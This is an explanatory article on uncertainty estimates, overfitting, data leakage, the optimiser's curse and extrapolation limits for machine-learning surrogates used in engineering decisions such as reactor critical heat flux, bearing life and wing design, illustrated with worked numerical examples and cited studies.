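# Uncertainty estimates and physical constraints for AI models that recommend engineering decisions

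## From a model's prediction to an engineering recommendation

Engineers now use machine-learning models to predict some of the numbers they need to keep equipment safe, such as how much heat a reactor fuel rod can give off before its cooling fails, how many more weeks a bearing will run, or how much power a transmission line will carry after a generator changes its output. Many of these models are surrogates, which are fast learned substitutes for an experiment or a slow physical simulation. In every new case, a surrogate's prediction is off by an amount nobody knows in advance. An uncertainty estimate gives a range of plausible error for each prediction, and a physical constraint rules out predictions that break a known law, such as the conservation of energy. Engineers use both to keep model errors from leading to equipment damage.

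Engineers train a model on measurements or simulation runs, and the model then predicts a quantity from the conditions of a new case. A decision rule compares the predicted quantity with a limit, the value beyond which engineers expect damage or failure. The result determines whether the recommendation is to run, slow down, repair or stop. Sensible rules keep some distance, called the margin, between the operating point and the limit, and the margin has to be large enough to cover errors in the prediction.

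Models used in maintenance usually predict remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles a component can run before it fails. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) pairs each range of predicted life with an action. An aircraft engine with a short predicted life goes to maintenance immediately, one with a medium predicted life is serviced during the next planned downtime, and one with a long predicted life stays in service under monitoring. Overestimating remaining life is the unsafe direction of error because it makes the engine look safer than it is.

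In reactor cooling, the predicted quantity is the critical heat flux, which is the heat flow through a surface at which boiling stops cooling the surface well and its temperature jumps. Operators have to keep the actual heat flow below this limit, so predicting too high a limit is unsafe.

Grid operators choose how much each power station generates, and physics then determines the flow through every line. A surrogate can predict those flows for thousands of candidate settings, including flows after the sudden loss of a line. The rule discards any setting that would load a line beyond its rating. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if protective equipment disconnects it, its load moves onto neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. The dangerous error is therefore to predict too low a flow, or too high a voltage where the voltage must stay above a minimum.

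Overestimating remaining useful life (RUL) rarely costs the same as underestimating it. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (2026) builds this difference into its cost function (CVaR, conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst outcomes). The function assigns one cost to planned work, including the consequences of acting earlier than necessary, and a separate, potentially much larger cost to a failure before the planned date. Ordinary model training instead minimises something like the mean squared error, which penalises a prediction that is ten weeks too long as much as one that is ten weeks too short.

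### Critical heat flux

In October 2023, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched an international benchmark on predicting critical heat flux. Its first phase drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*). Much of the best evidence on uncertainty methods in engineering therefore concerns this one quantity.

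Fuel pellets sit inside a metal tube, the cladding, and water flows past the outside. In normal operation, small bubbles form on the cladding, grow and detach, and cooler liquid takes their place. This stirring removes enough heat to keep the metal relatively cool even when the heat flow is high. If the heat flow rises far enough, liquid can no longer reach the metal, probably because the bubbles crowd together. Heat then has to cross a layer of vapour by conduction and radiation, which carry heat poorly at normal cladding temperatures. The pellet keeps producing heat at nearly the same rate, so the cladding gets hotter until all that heat can pass through the vapour. By then the surface may be too hot for water to wet it, and the dry patch can spread along the rod. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues describe this sequence in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition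 Models*, a draft report from staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and note that the fuel may fail within a very short time.

That is the mechanism in pressurised-water reactors. In boiling-water reactors the usual problem is dryout, in which the thin film of water on the rod disappears. The temperature typically rises less sharply than in pressurised-water reactors, but a rod left in that state also eventually fails. *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists cladding failure and fuel melt as possible outcomes of a large enough temperature rise. Failed cladding releases radioactive fission products into the cooling water.

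Engineers measure the margin by dividing the predicted critical heat flux at a point by the actual heat flux there. The transition happens when the true ratio is 1. If a model overpredicts the critical heat flux by 30%, the calculated ratio is 1.3 at that point, which seems safe. NRC staff call such a prediction non-conservative because it places the transition later than it occurs.

Analysts also use the ratio to decide where to look. Kaizer and colleagues work through a test assembly with 25 rods and 36 water channels, with predictions at 48 heights in each channel. Of these 1,728 predictions, analysts treat the point with the lowest ratio as the closest to trouble. An overprediction at the true weakest point raises the ratio there, so another point may look weakest.

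Matteo Bucci, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated in MIT News' *Getting to the bottom of the “boiling crisis”* (2019) that raising the critical heat flux by 10 to 20% would raise power output by the same proportion. A model that only predicts a higher critical heat flux appears to offer the same gain. Engineers don't simply add an enormous safety margin to such predictions, because too much caution wastes output, and therefore money, every day.

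### Learned models and the data behind them

After more than a century of research, there is still no complete theory of the boiling crisis, so practical formulas for it are based mainly on experiments. Machine-learning models fit the data better. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) reports a root-mean-square percentage error of 36% for the standard look-up table on the benchmark data, compared with 12% for machine-learning models from an earlier study.

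Six such models already ship with CTF, a code that computes flow and heat transfer channel by channel through a bundle of fuel rods. *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers trained them on about 24,300 measurements from heated tubes. The developers shuffled the measurements and used 90% as training data to set the models' internal parameters. They used another 5% as held-out data, which play no part in fitting the parameters, to choose between network designs. They set aside the last 5%, or 1,216 measurements, as test data until the end, to estimate the error on new cases. The separation matters because a flexible model can fit accidental features of its training data (overfitting), which makes its error on those data lower than its error on new cases.

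A model's test error indicates its accuracy only on cases that resemble the test data. One of the six models, a hybrid that adds a learned correction to the look-up table, had a median error of about 7% on the tube test data. Its median error was 15.5% on 4,863 measurements from bundles of rods, the geometry that reactors use. It was still more accurate than the look-up table alone, which had a median error of 23.5%.

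For safety, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Every method in the comparison, learned or traditional, had a median error on the safe side, meaning that the typical prediction was too low, but individual predictions could still be too high. The hybrid had the smallest median error and the most even balance between high and low predictions, and 29% of its predictions were off by more than 25% in one direction or the other. A more accurate model can therefore lose some of the protection that an unplanned bias toward low predictions had provided.

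The learned model's prediction also depends on the local flow and steam content, which CTF has to compute because no instrument measures them at every point. When Furlong and colleagues varied only the coefficient for turbulent mixing between channels in one reference bundle, the margin ratio at the critical location moved by more than 45%. They used the look-up table as the predictor throughout. Regulators look for much smaller effects. In its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* of a method from the reactor company NuScale, NRC staff judged that the simulation's vertical mesh size required a separate 1% allowance. They waived it after NuScale showed that its chosen mesh was already conservative by about 1%.

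### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Kaizer and colleagues use "error" for the gap between one prediction and the corresponding true value, and "uncertainty" for the spread to expect in future predictions. Engineers can compute errors only after an experiment, so when they make a decision about next month's operation, they have to rely on the uncertainty.

Part of that spread is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system or its measurements. More data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, two bearings from one production line can fail in different weeks under the same load. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. A model trained on few heavily loaded bearings has high epistemic uncertainty when it makes a prediction for one.

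Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, separate the two with the law of total variance. Let θ stand for the parameters of the model, which the data pin down only to a range of plausible values, and y for the quantity to predict. Then:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The first term is aleatoric. It is the variance of y with the parameters held fixed, averaged over their plausible values. The second term is epistemic. It is the variance of the mean prediction as the parameters range over those values. For a straight line through the origin, y = θx plus noise, the aleatoric part is the noise variance, which is the same at every x. The epistemic part is x² times the variance of θ, so even a small uncertainty in the slope makes y very uncertain far from the origin.

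Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps engineers choose a remedy. If the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, another test campaign may pay for itself, but if it is mostly aleatoric, testing will not help much and the margin has to cover the scatter. In practice the two are often hard to separate, as Nemani and colleagues concede, and many commercial tools report only the total.

Wu and colleagues warn that nuclear engineers have traditionally described epistemic uncertainty with intervals, without assigning probabilities to the values inside them, whereas Bayesian analysts assign probabilities to both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Intervals from the two traditions therefore may not be comparable.

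Leaving out either part of the uncertainty makes a model overconfident, meaning its stated uncertainty is too small for its errors. Cazzola and colleagues worry about the aleatoric part because critical heat flux scatters much more under some conditions than others. If a model treats this natural fluctuation as noise to suppress, its predicted range will be too narrow where boiling is least regular.

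### A bearing with the right mean and the wrong spread

In an example from Nemani and colleagues, a model predicts that a bearing will last 120 weeks, plus or minus 15, with 95% confidence. If the possible lifetimes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is 15 / 1.96 = 7.65 weeks.

The plant's decision rule is to accept a 1% chance that the bearing fails before it is replaced. In a normal distribution, 1% of values fall more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 7.65 weeks, that distance is 2.326 × 7.65 = 17.8 weeks. The mean is week 120, so the replacement date is 120 − 17.8 = 102.2, or week 102.

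Suppose the mean is correct but the true standard deviation is 20 weeks. The replacement date is then 17.8 / 20 = 0.89 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of failure by that date is about 19%, nineteen times the risk the plant agreed to. To hold the risk at 1%, the plant would have had to replace the bearing around week 73. The stated 95% interval of 105 to 135 weeks would contain about 55% of cases.

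The predictions are right on average, so checking their average error would not reveal this fault. The fault still does as much damage as a mean prediction 11 weeks too long with the spread left at 7.65.

The pattern of early failures also depends on which kind of uncertainty the model left out. If individual bearings vary more than the model assumed, about nineteen of the hundred bearings in a plant should fail early. But suppose the 7.65 weeks covers that variation correctly and the model omits an epistemic part, perhaps because its training data didn't include this plant's lubricant. Variances add, so the missing part has a standard deviation of √(20² − 7.65²), or about 18.5 weeks, and all the bearings in the plant share the same error. The average risk is still 19%, but early failures are now correlated within each plant. In half of such plants, the expected number of early failures is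 one or fewer, while in roughly one in six, more than half of the bearings would fail before the replacement date.

The 2026 scheduling study similarly simulates five increasing levels of error in predicted life while keeping the central value fixed. At the higher levels, two machines with different predicted lives may fail at about the same time or in the reverse order, so even the ranking of which to repair first becomes unreliable.

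### What a bound has to specify

Reactor regulation provides an example of a well-formed claim. NRC's *Standard Review Plan 4.4 Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007) looks for at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod does not undergo the boiling transition in normal operation or expected disturbances. The probability applies to the rod, while the confidence level accounts for engineers estimating their formula's error from a finite number of experiments. The claim is also conditional, so when a plant applies to raise its power, reviewers have to check that the formula stays within the range of its validation data.

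"Plus or minus 15 weeks" is a weaker claim. It bounds the life of one bearing from both sides, when the plant needs only the lower bound, and deriving a 1% rule from its 95% probability requires assuming a bell-shaped distribution. It also holds only if 7.65 is the right standard deviation. More elaborate methods rest on assumptions too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) judged that no approach could yet mathematically guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates without an unrealistic assumption, most often that new cases will resemble old ones. Before acting on a recommendation, an engineer therefore needs to know what its error bound covers, with what probability, and under what assumptions.

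## Overfitting, leaked data and choosing by predicted score

Developers usually justify a surrogate by its error on held-out test data. That check catches overfitting fairly well, but it is much less reliable when the test answers have leaked into the model or when an optimiser searches through many predictions and keeps the best one.

### Overfitting

Suppose a motor runs 10 + 2x degrees above room temperature at load setting x. An engineer who doesn't know this formula measures the temperature rise at settings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The thermometer errors are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1 degree, so the readings are 11, 11, 15, 15 and 19. The least-squares straight line through them is 10.2 + 2x. It misses each reading by about 1 degree but is only 0.2 degrees above the true value at every setting.

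A quartic curve, which has five adjustable coefficients, passes through all five readings exactly. Halfway between the settings, its root-mean-square error is about 1.2 degrees. At settings 0.5 and 3.5, it predicts a motor temperature 1.6 degrees too low, which is the unsafe direction.

The quartic overfits because it has fitted the random errors in the thermometer readings. One model overfits relative to another if it has lower error on the training data but higher expected error on new cases. A gap between training and test error is not enough to show overfitting, because even the straight line has one.

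To see where the extra error comes from, imagine that the engineer repeats the five measurements many times, with fresh, independent thermometer errors of variance σ², and refits the model each time. Write f(x) for the true temperature, f̂(x) for the fitted one and y for a new reading at setting x. Then:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The first term is the noise in the new reading, which no model can predict. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the average fit and the truth. The third is the variance, which measures how widely the individual fits scatter around that average. For a least-squares fit of p coefficients to n readings, the variance averaged over the measured settings is σ²p/n, so each added coefficient increases it. The table gives expected squared errors over the five settings, with σ = 1 degree.

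| Model | Coefficients | Squared bias | Variance | Error on training readings | Error on new readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The constant is too rigid and the quartic too flexible. Training error alone would favour the quartic.

Contrary to what one might expect from this table, many neural networks with more parameters than data points predict new cases well. In such a model, infinitely many sets of parameter values can fit the data exactly, and the quality of the predictions depends on which set the training procedure finds.

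For example, suppose the motor model is a straight line plus five very narrow spikes, one at each measured setting, so it has seven coefficients for five readings. Each spike rises 0.1 degrees per unit of its coefficient, and training finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, which adjusts coefficients in small steps, does this for linear models if it starts from zero. The result is the line 10.14 + 2.02x with a spike of roughly 1 degree, up or down, at each reading. The training error is zero, but the spikes that fit the noise affect almost no other prediction. Halfway between the settings, the model is within about 0.2 degrees of the truth, far closer than the quartic.

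A real network's fit is not guaranteed to be this harmless, even if the network has fewer parameters than data points. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample network for critical heat flux with about 8,500 parameters, trained on nearly 19,700 measurements. Its root-mean-square percentage error was 12.5% on the training data and 13.4% on the test data, which suggests little overfitting. But when only the tube diameter changes, its predicted critical heat flux falls from 658 kW/m² at 2 mm to 305 at 5 mm, rises to 450 at 8 mm, falls to 377 at 11 mm and rises to 484 at 15 mm. The standard look-up table has a built-in correction that makes the value fall steadily as diameter increases.

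A random test set probably has few points along any one such slice, so these swings barely affect the average error. Le Corre and colleagues therefore ask participants in the international benchmark to submit predictions along ten slices and to check that the trends are physically sensible.

### Equal test scores, different predictions

Those swings may also reflect underspecification, which means that the training data and the test do not determine which of several models is right. Models with equal test scores can then give different results in use.

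Adding x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) to the motor's fitted line gives one model, and subtracting it gives another. The expression is zero at every measured setting, so if the test readings come from those settings too, both models get exactly the same test score as the line. At setting 0.5, their predictions differ by 6.6 degrees. A single reading there would distinguish between them, which no number of extra readings at the measured settings could do.

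Neural networks get this kind of variety from training, which starts from random weights. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* that different starting weights lead to different final weights and predictions.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that two surrogates can have identical mean squared errors while one selects the best available design and the other selects the worst. This is possible because the average does not depend on which designs the errors fall on.

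### Leakage

Data leakage happens when a model gets information about the answers, in training or through its inputs, that it would not have in use. This lowers the test error without making the model better. Testing on more held-out data won't reveal the problem if the new data have the same leak.

Critical heat flux provides an unusually clean example. In the tube experiments, water enters at a known temperature, absorbs heat along the tube and leaves partly as steam. The data include the outlet quality, which is roughly the fraction of steam at the exit. This is a calculated value, which comes from the heat flux through the conservation of energy, as Cazzola and colleagues show. Their equations can be rearranged to give the heat flux q:

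q = (GD / 4L) × (X·h + Δh)

Here G is the mass flow per unit area, D the tube diameter, L the heated length and X the outlet quality. The symbol h stands for the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water at the test pressure, and Δh, the inlet subcooling, is the heat needed to bring a kilogram of the incoming water to its boiling point.

One entry in the database describes a tube 4 mm wide and 0.396 m long at a pressure of 100 kPa, with G = 142.7 kg/m²s, X = 0.79 and Δh = 317 kJ/kg. At that pressure, h is about 2,258 kJ/kg. The formula gives 0.360 × (1,784 + 317) = 757 kW/m², which is the recorded critical heat flux. For the same entry, the look-up table predicts 687 kW/m² and the sample neural network predicts 839 kW/m².

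A network that receives all of these inputs can learn the heat balance and get an almost perfect test score without learning anything about boiling. It would be useless in service, because the outlet quality of a running tube depends on its actual heat flux. The network would return that heat flux, so the calculated margin ratio would be 1 at every power level.

To prevent this leak, Le Corre and colleagues tell participants who use outlet quality to omit at least one other quantity in the heat balance, and their blind test withholds the inlet temperature and subcooling. Cazzola and colleagues omit the same two. Furlong and colleagues instead keep the subcooling and omit the outlet quality. They also describe an earlier study that used the outlet quality, inlet temperature, subcooling, flow, pressure and tube dimensions as inputs. Together these supply all the inputs to the heat balance,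 so the study's reported errors are weak evidence about how well its models predict boiling.

A look-up table can leak test data in a different way. Furlong and colleagues rejected the standard look-up table as the starting point for their hybrid models because it had been built from the same measurements they were using for training and testing. A hybrid model based on that table would contain information from the test measurements even if its learned correction were trained without them.

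This applies to the look-up-table hybrid in the CTF code. The leak may partly explain why the hybrid's error is lower on tubes than on rod bundles, though the change of geometry is probably the larger cause. The table smooths over many measurements and has large errors even on its own source data, so it can't reveal individual measurements very precisely. The leak also makes the table itself look more accurate than it is on held-out tube data, so when a model without the table beats it there, the comparison if anything understates the model's advantage.

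Maintenance data can leak between training and test sets when time windows overlap. A model of remaining useful life typically reads a window of recent sensor readings, perhaps the last 30. If the next window starts one reading later, the two share 29 readings and have almost the same remaining life. If developers shuffle the windows before splitting them, the training data will contain near-copies of most test windows.

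Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect of leaked data using a bearing that ran until it failed. Their network classified how far through its life the bearing was. With shuffled windows, its accuracy was 99.9%. When they first cut the recording into separate stretches and put each whole stretch in the training, validation or test set, accuracy fell to 30%, about as good as guessing. The drop is so extreme partly because one bearing provides very little data.

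The same network did much better on 100 simulated aircraft engines, where it accounted for 86% of the variance in remaining life. But Shamim and colleagues again split the data by stretches, here about 150 readings long, and the engines average about 206 readings each. Stretches from one engine can therefore end up in both the training and the test set. Although these stretches don't overlap, they share that engine's peculiarities and failure date. Putting all of an engine's data in the same set would prevent this leak.

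Even that precaution doesn't stop every leak. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) keeps test engines out of the fitting but sets each engine's baseline from the first fifth of its life, a period whose length is known only after the engine has failed. The paper discloses this and leaves recalculating with a fixed window to future work.

### Inflated results in the literature

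These faults are widespread in scientific machine learning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) cites a compilation by Kapoor and Narayanan of reproducibility problems in 294 articles across 17 fields, and lists leakage among the common causes.

Their own survey deals mainly with weak baselines. It covers articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems, and that compare its speed with a conventional solver's. A fair comparison must use an efficient conventional method and run both methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, since a conventional solver also gets faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. Of the 76 articles that reported beating a conventional solver, 60 (79%) failed at least one of these requirements.

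McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. One reported thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown, and another fell to sevenfold.

Selective reporting adds to the problem. In a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, of which 220 gave only positive results and none gave only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 articles on physics-informed networks, which researchers generally expect to be slower than conventional solvers for these problems. Only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the articles that reported outperforming conventional solvers.

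The 79% figure doesn't apply directly to models of critical heat flux or engine life, since the survey ended in April 2023, concerned speed, and excluded surrogates that predict only overall quantities. The figure still matters for safety, because an engineer who believes an inflated speed-up may give up a solver with well-understood errors for very little gain in speed.

Few audits have been done since then. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) examines the 2021 paper that introduced the Fourier Neural Operator, a widely used network for predicting whole flow fields. The audit does not rerun the paper's experiments. It grades each claim separately, because a single paper can have strong evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. McGreivy and Hakim cut the 2021 paper's claimed speedup from a factor of 1,000 to 7.

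Some researchers now commit to their hypotheses and decision criteria before running experiments. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), a study of surrogates for stress in solid parts, recorded both in dated documents before the four runs that determine whether its claims hold. Advance registration makes it harder to drop a comparison that turned out badly, but it doesn't fix a weak baseline.

### The optimiser's curse

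A model can pass a fair test and still give a bad recommendation if an optimiser chooses among its predictions. For example, a surrogate might predict the margins of 100 designs, none of which has any margin. Each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5%. An optimiser then recommends the design with the largest predicted margin.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the top-scoring design has an expected apparent margin of 2.51 × 5%, or about 12.5%, even though its true margin is zero. The chance of an apparent margin at least that large is 0.6% for a design picked in advance and about 46% for the top-scoring design of the 100.

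James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It occurs even when the individual predictions are unbiased, and it grows slowly as the search widens. The expected apparent margin is 7.7% for the best of 10 designs and 16.2% for the best of 1,000. Ma and Zhao prove a more general limit. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overprediction for the chosen design is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N designs, or about 21% in the example with 100.

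Choosing by predicted score is still better than choosing at random when the designs differ. If the true margins in the example are also normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5%, the highest of 100 predictions averages 17.7%. The true margin of that design averages 8.9%, which is half the predicted margin but still well above the average of zero for a design chosen at random.

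The same effect occurs when developers compare many models on one validation set and report the best score. Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, tuned surrogates in several ways and found that their ranking in cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn, differed from their ranking on the test designs.

Real surrogates can do worse than the simple calculation suggests, because their errors are larger for some inputs than for others. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) found worst-case errors about ten times the mean error for heat conduction. A random test set contains few such cases, but an optimiser's search may lead straight to them.

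Yeh's study shows this happening in the design of power modules, the switching components in electric vehicles and renewable-energy converters. Yeh used a database of 60 simulated designs, with 12 reserved for testing, to build surrogates that predicted warping, stress in a brittle ceramic layer and strain in the solder. Optimisers then searched for layer thicknesses and ceramic materials that would keep all three low. Yeh ran full simulations of selected designs, which took about 2.9 hours each. The warping predictions were off by only 0.5% on average, but at the edges of the allowed range, where the optimisers' designs lay, the surrogate underestimated ceramic stress by up to 26%.

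Yeh added the new simulations to the training data and repeated the search. Two rounds of this cut the error to between 1 and 10%. None of the confirmed designs had a lower ceramic stress than the best design in the original database, although the surrogate had predicted an improvement. The stress values depend on how finely the simulation divides the ceramic, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

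*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic failure in aircraft wing design. An optimiser used up to 4,096 surrogate predictions to search for wings with a high ratio of lift to drag, then sent the 32 highest-scoring designs to a detailed flow simulation. Only 0%, 26% and 37% of these simulations returned a valid result at low, medium and high load. The surrogate was trained only on successful simulations, and it often gave high scores to shapes that the simulation software could not handle. A wing may still perform well if its simulation fails, but the engineer has no simulation result to confirm it.

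Classifiers trained to predict these failures were of limited help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data but 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimisers' proposals. Feeding simulation results back into the search helped more. One such method raised the share of valid results to 77% at medium and high load, but the share reached only 4% at low load.

### Penalising uncertain designs

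One remedy is to penalise designs whose predictions are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) replaces the predicted performance with a pessimistic bound that includes the model's uncertainty. For a margin, the score could be the predicted value minus two standard deviations. A design with a predicted margin of 12% and a standard deviation of 8% then scores −4% and ranks below one with a predicted margin of 9% and a standard deviation of 2%, which scores 5%. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses similar bounds to decide which designs are safe to test.

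The penalty changes the choice only if the stated uncertainty is larger where the errors are larger. In the example with 100 designs, every prediction has the same standard deviation, so the penalty lowers all the scores equally and the same design wins. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't protect the engineer either. It subtracts 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.2%, which still leaves the winner with an apparent margin of 4.3% on average. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 100 is, and therefore that the winner's is. To be 95% sure about the winner, the engineer has to subtract about 3.3 standard deviations, or 16%.

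Another option is to run slow simulations only for designs whose predictions are uncertain. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) accepts the design the surrogate predicts is best if an uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to the full solver. This saves computing time, but an overconfident model would let bad designs through without a simulation.

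Ma and Zhao propose auditing the surrogate the way engineers will use it. The auditor repeatedly draws a fresh pool of candidates, has the surrogate pick a winner, and checks only that winner with an experiment or full simulation. If 59 winners in a row pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of winners are bad. With pools of 100, getting the same guarantee by checking randomly chosen designs takes roughly 6,000 checks without a failure, because the auditor has to show that faults affect fewer than about 1 design in 2,000.

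In Ma and Zhao's experiments with 432 trained surrogates, the audit score tracked the quality of the eventual choices much better than R², the usual measure of fit. Its rank correlation with that quality was between 0.80 and 0.94 with 120 rounds of auditing, while the correlation for R² fell as low as 0.33. The tasks were choosing settings and architectures for machine-learning models, where they knew the true score of every candidate, so the numbers may differ for engineering designs such as wings or fuel rods. An audit also covers only one trained model and one source of candidates, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining or when the designs under consideration change.

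## Predictions outside the range of the data

Held-out tests and audits check a surrogate under conditions that someone has measured or simulated. Engineers often want predictions for other conditions, such as a higher power level, a wider pipe or a hotter summer. Interpolation is prediction within the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it.

The motor in the earlier example runs 10 + 2x degrees above room temperature at load setting x, and its readings stop at setting 4. At setting 6, the true temperature rise is 22 degrees. The straight line fitted to the readings predicts 22.2, and the quartic predicts 151. A regression tree sorts the training readings into groups and predicts the average of a group, so its prediction can't exceed 19, the highest reading. That is at least 3 degrees too low, and underestimating the temperature is unsafe.

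The line predicts well only because the motor's temperature happens to keep following it. If the cooling fan reached its top speed at setting 4 and the temperature then rose by 5 degrees per setting, the five readings would be the same but the true value at setting 6 would be 28.

### Many inputs at once

With one input, an engineer can easily detect extrapolation by comparing the new value with the lowest and highest values in the data. With several inputs, each can lie within its own range while the combination is new. Suppose an engineer tests the motor at heavy loads in winter and light loads in summer. A heavy load on a hot day passes both range checks, but the engineer has no measurements from similar conditions, which are the most likely to overheat the motor.

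The convex hull gives a stricter test. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training points. In any number of dimensions, a new point x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points x₁ to xₙ:

x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

The motor tests lie in a diagonal band from cold and heavily loaded to hot and lightly loaded. No weighted average of them is both hot and heavily loaded, so the check flags that combination.

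The convex hull of the data can be far smaller than the box formed by each input's range. If an engineer starts from a central condition and varies one of d inputs at a time to both ends of its range, the hull of those tests fills 1/d! of the box. That is half the box for two inputs, 1/120 for five, and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

For models with thousands of inputs, almost every new case is outside the hull, so the test no longer separates risky predictions from routine ones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* and add that computing the whole hull becomes impractical because its number of faces grows so fast. (Checking a single point is easier, since it only requires a search for suitable weights.) They instead count a case as extrapolation if at least one variable is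 outside its own range in the training data. Every such case is also outside the hull, but this check misses new combinations like the heavy load on a hot day.

The hull test has the opposite weakness where the data have gaps. If the motor tests covered settings 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, setting 2 would be inside the hull, even if the fan changes speed there and the motor behaves unlike anything in the data. Measuring the distance to the nearest training points helps find such gaps, but the engineer then has to decide how many millimetres of pipe diameter to treat as equivalent to one megapascal of pressure.

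### The critical heat flux benchmark

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark on critical heat flux deliberately tested extrapolation. By the time *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presented the first-phase results, the benchmark had grown to 48 models from 31 institutions. Participants trained their models on 24,579 public measurements from heated tubes, then submitted predictions for 560 points whose answers the organisers had withheld.

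About 250 of the blind points were outside the range of the public data. Of these, 219 came from tubes wider than 16 mm, the largest diameter in the public data, and some of these tubes were as wide as 37.5 mm. Another 34 had a mass flow above 8,000 kg/m²s, up to 18,580, compared with a public maximum of about 7,700.

The organisers also applied the convex-hull test, using five inputs: diameter, heated length, pressure, flow and outlet quality. They added each blind point to the public data and calculated how much the hull's volume grew. If the volume did not grow, they classed the point as interpolation. For the other points, they measured how far the model had to extrapolate by taking the fifth root of the added volume, which converts a five-dimensional volume into a length.

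| Test data | Points | Error of the best models compared with the standard look-up table |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | 24,579 | Up to 3 to 5 times lower |
| Blind points inside the range | About 310 | Up to 2 to 3 times lower |
| Blind points, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | Up to 2 times lower |
| Blind points, flow above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | No comparison possible |

Accuracy fell markedly outside the range of the data. The table shows the best of 48 models, and an engineer choosing before seeing the blind results might have picked a much worse one. An error half the look-up table's may still be large, since the ratio doesn't show how accurate the look-up table is for such wide tubes.

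Tree-based models did better than neural networks at large diameters. A likely reason is that a tree repeats its last prediction beyond the edge of the data, whereas a neural network tends to continue whatever slope it had there. Repeating the last value limits the error but can still be unsafe. Under the look-up table's usual correction, the critical heat flux is inversely proportional to the square root of the diameter. If that is right, a tree that predicts correctly at 16 mm and repeats the value at 25 mm gives a prediction that is 25% too high, because √(25/16) = 1.25.

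Most models showed no obvious overfitting along the ten artificial slices, in which only one input changes at a time. Where there were data, their predictions were mostly consistent along the slices for flow and outlet quality, and varied more with diameter. Where data were missing, the models disagreed widely, even at points inside the overall range of the data. All the models had learned from the same measurements, which evidently weren't enough to determine the answer at those points.

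The organisers called these conclusions preliminary in September 2025, when a working paper with detailed results for each model was still in progress. No final report appears to have replaced them yet.

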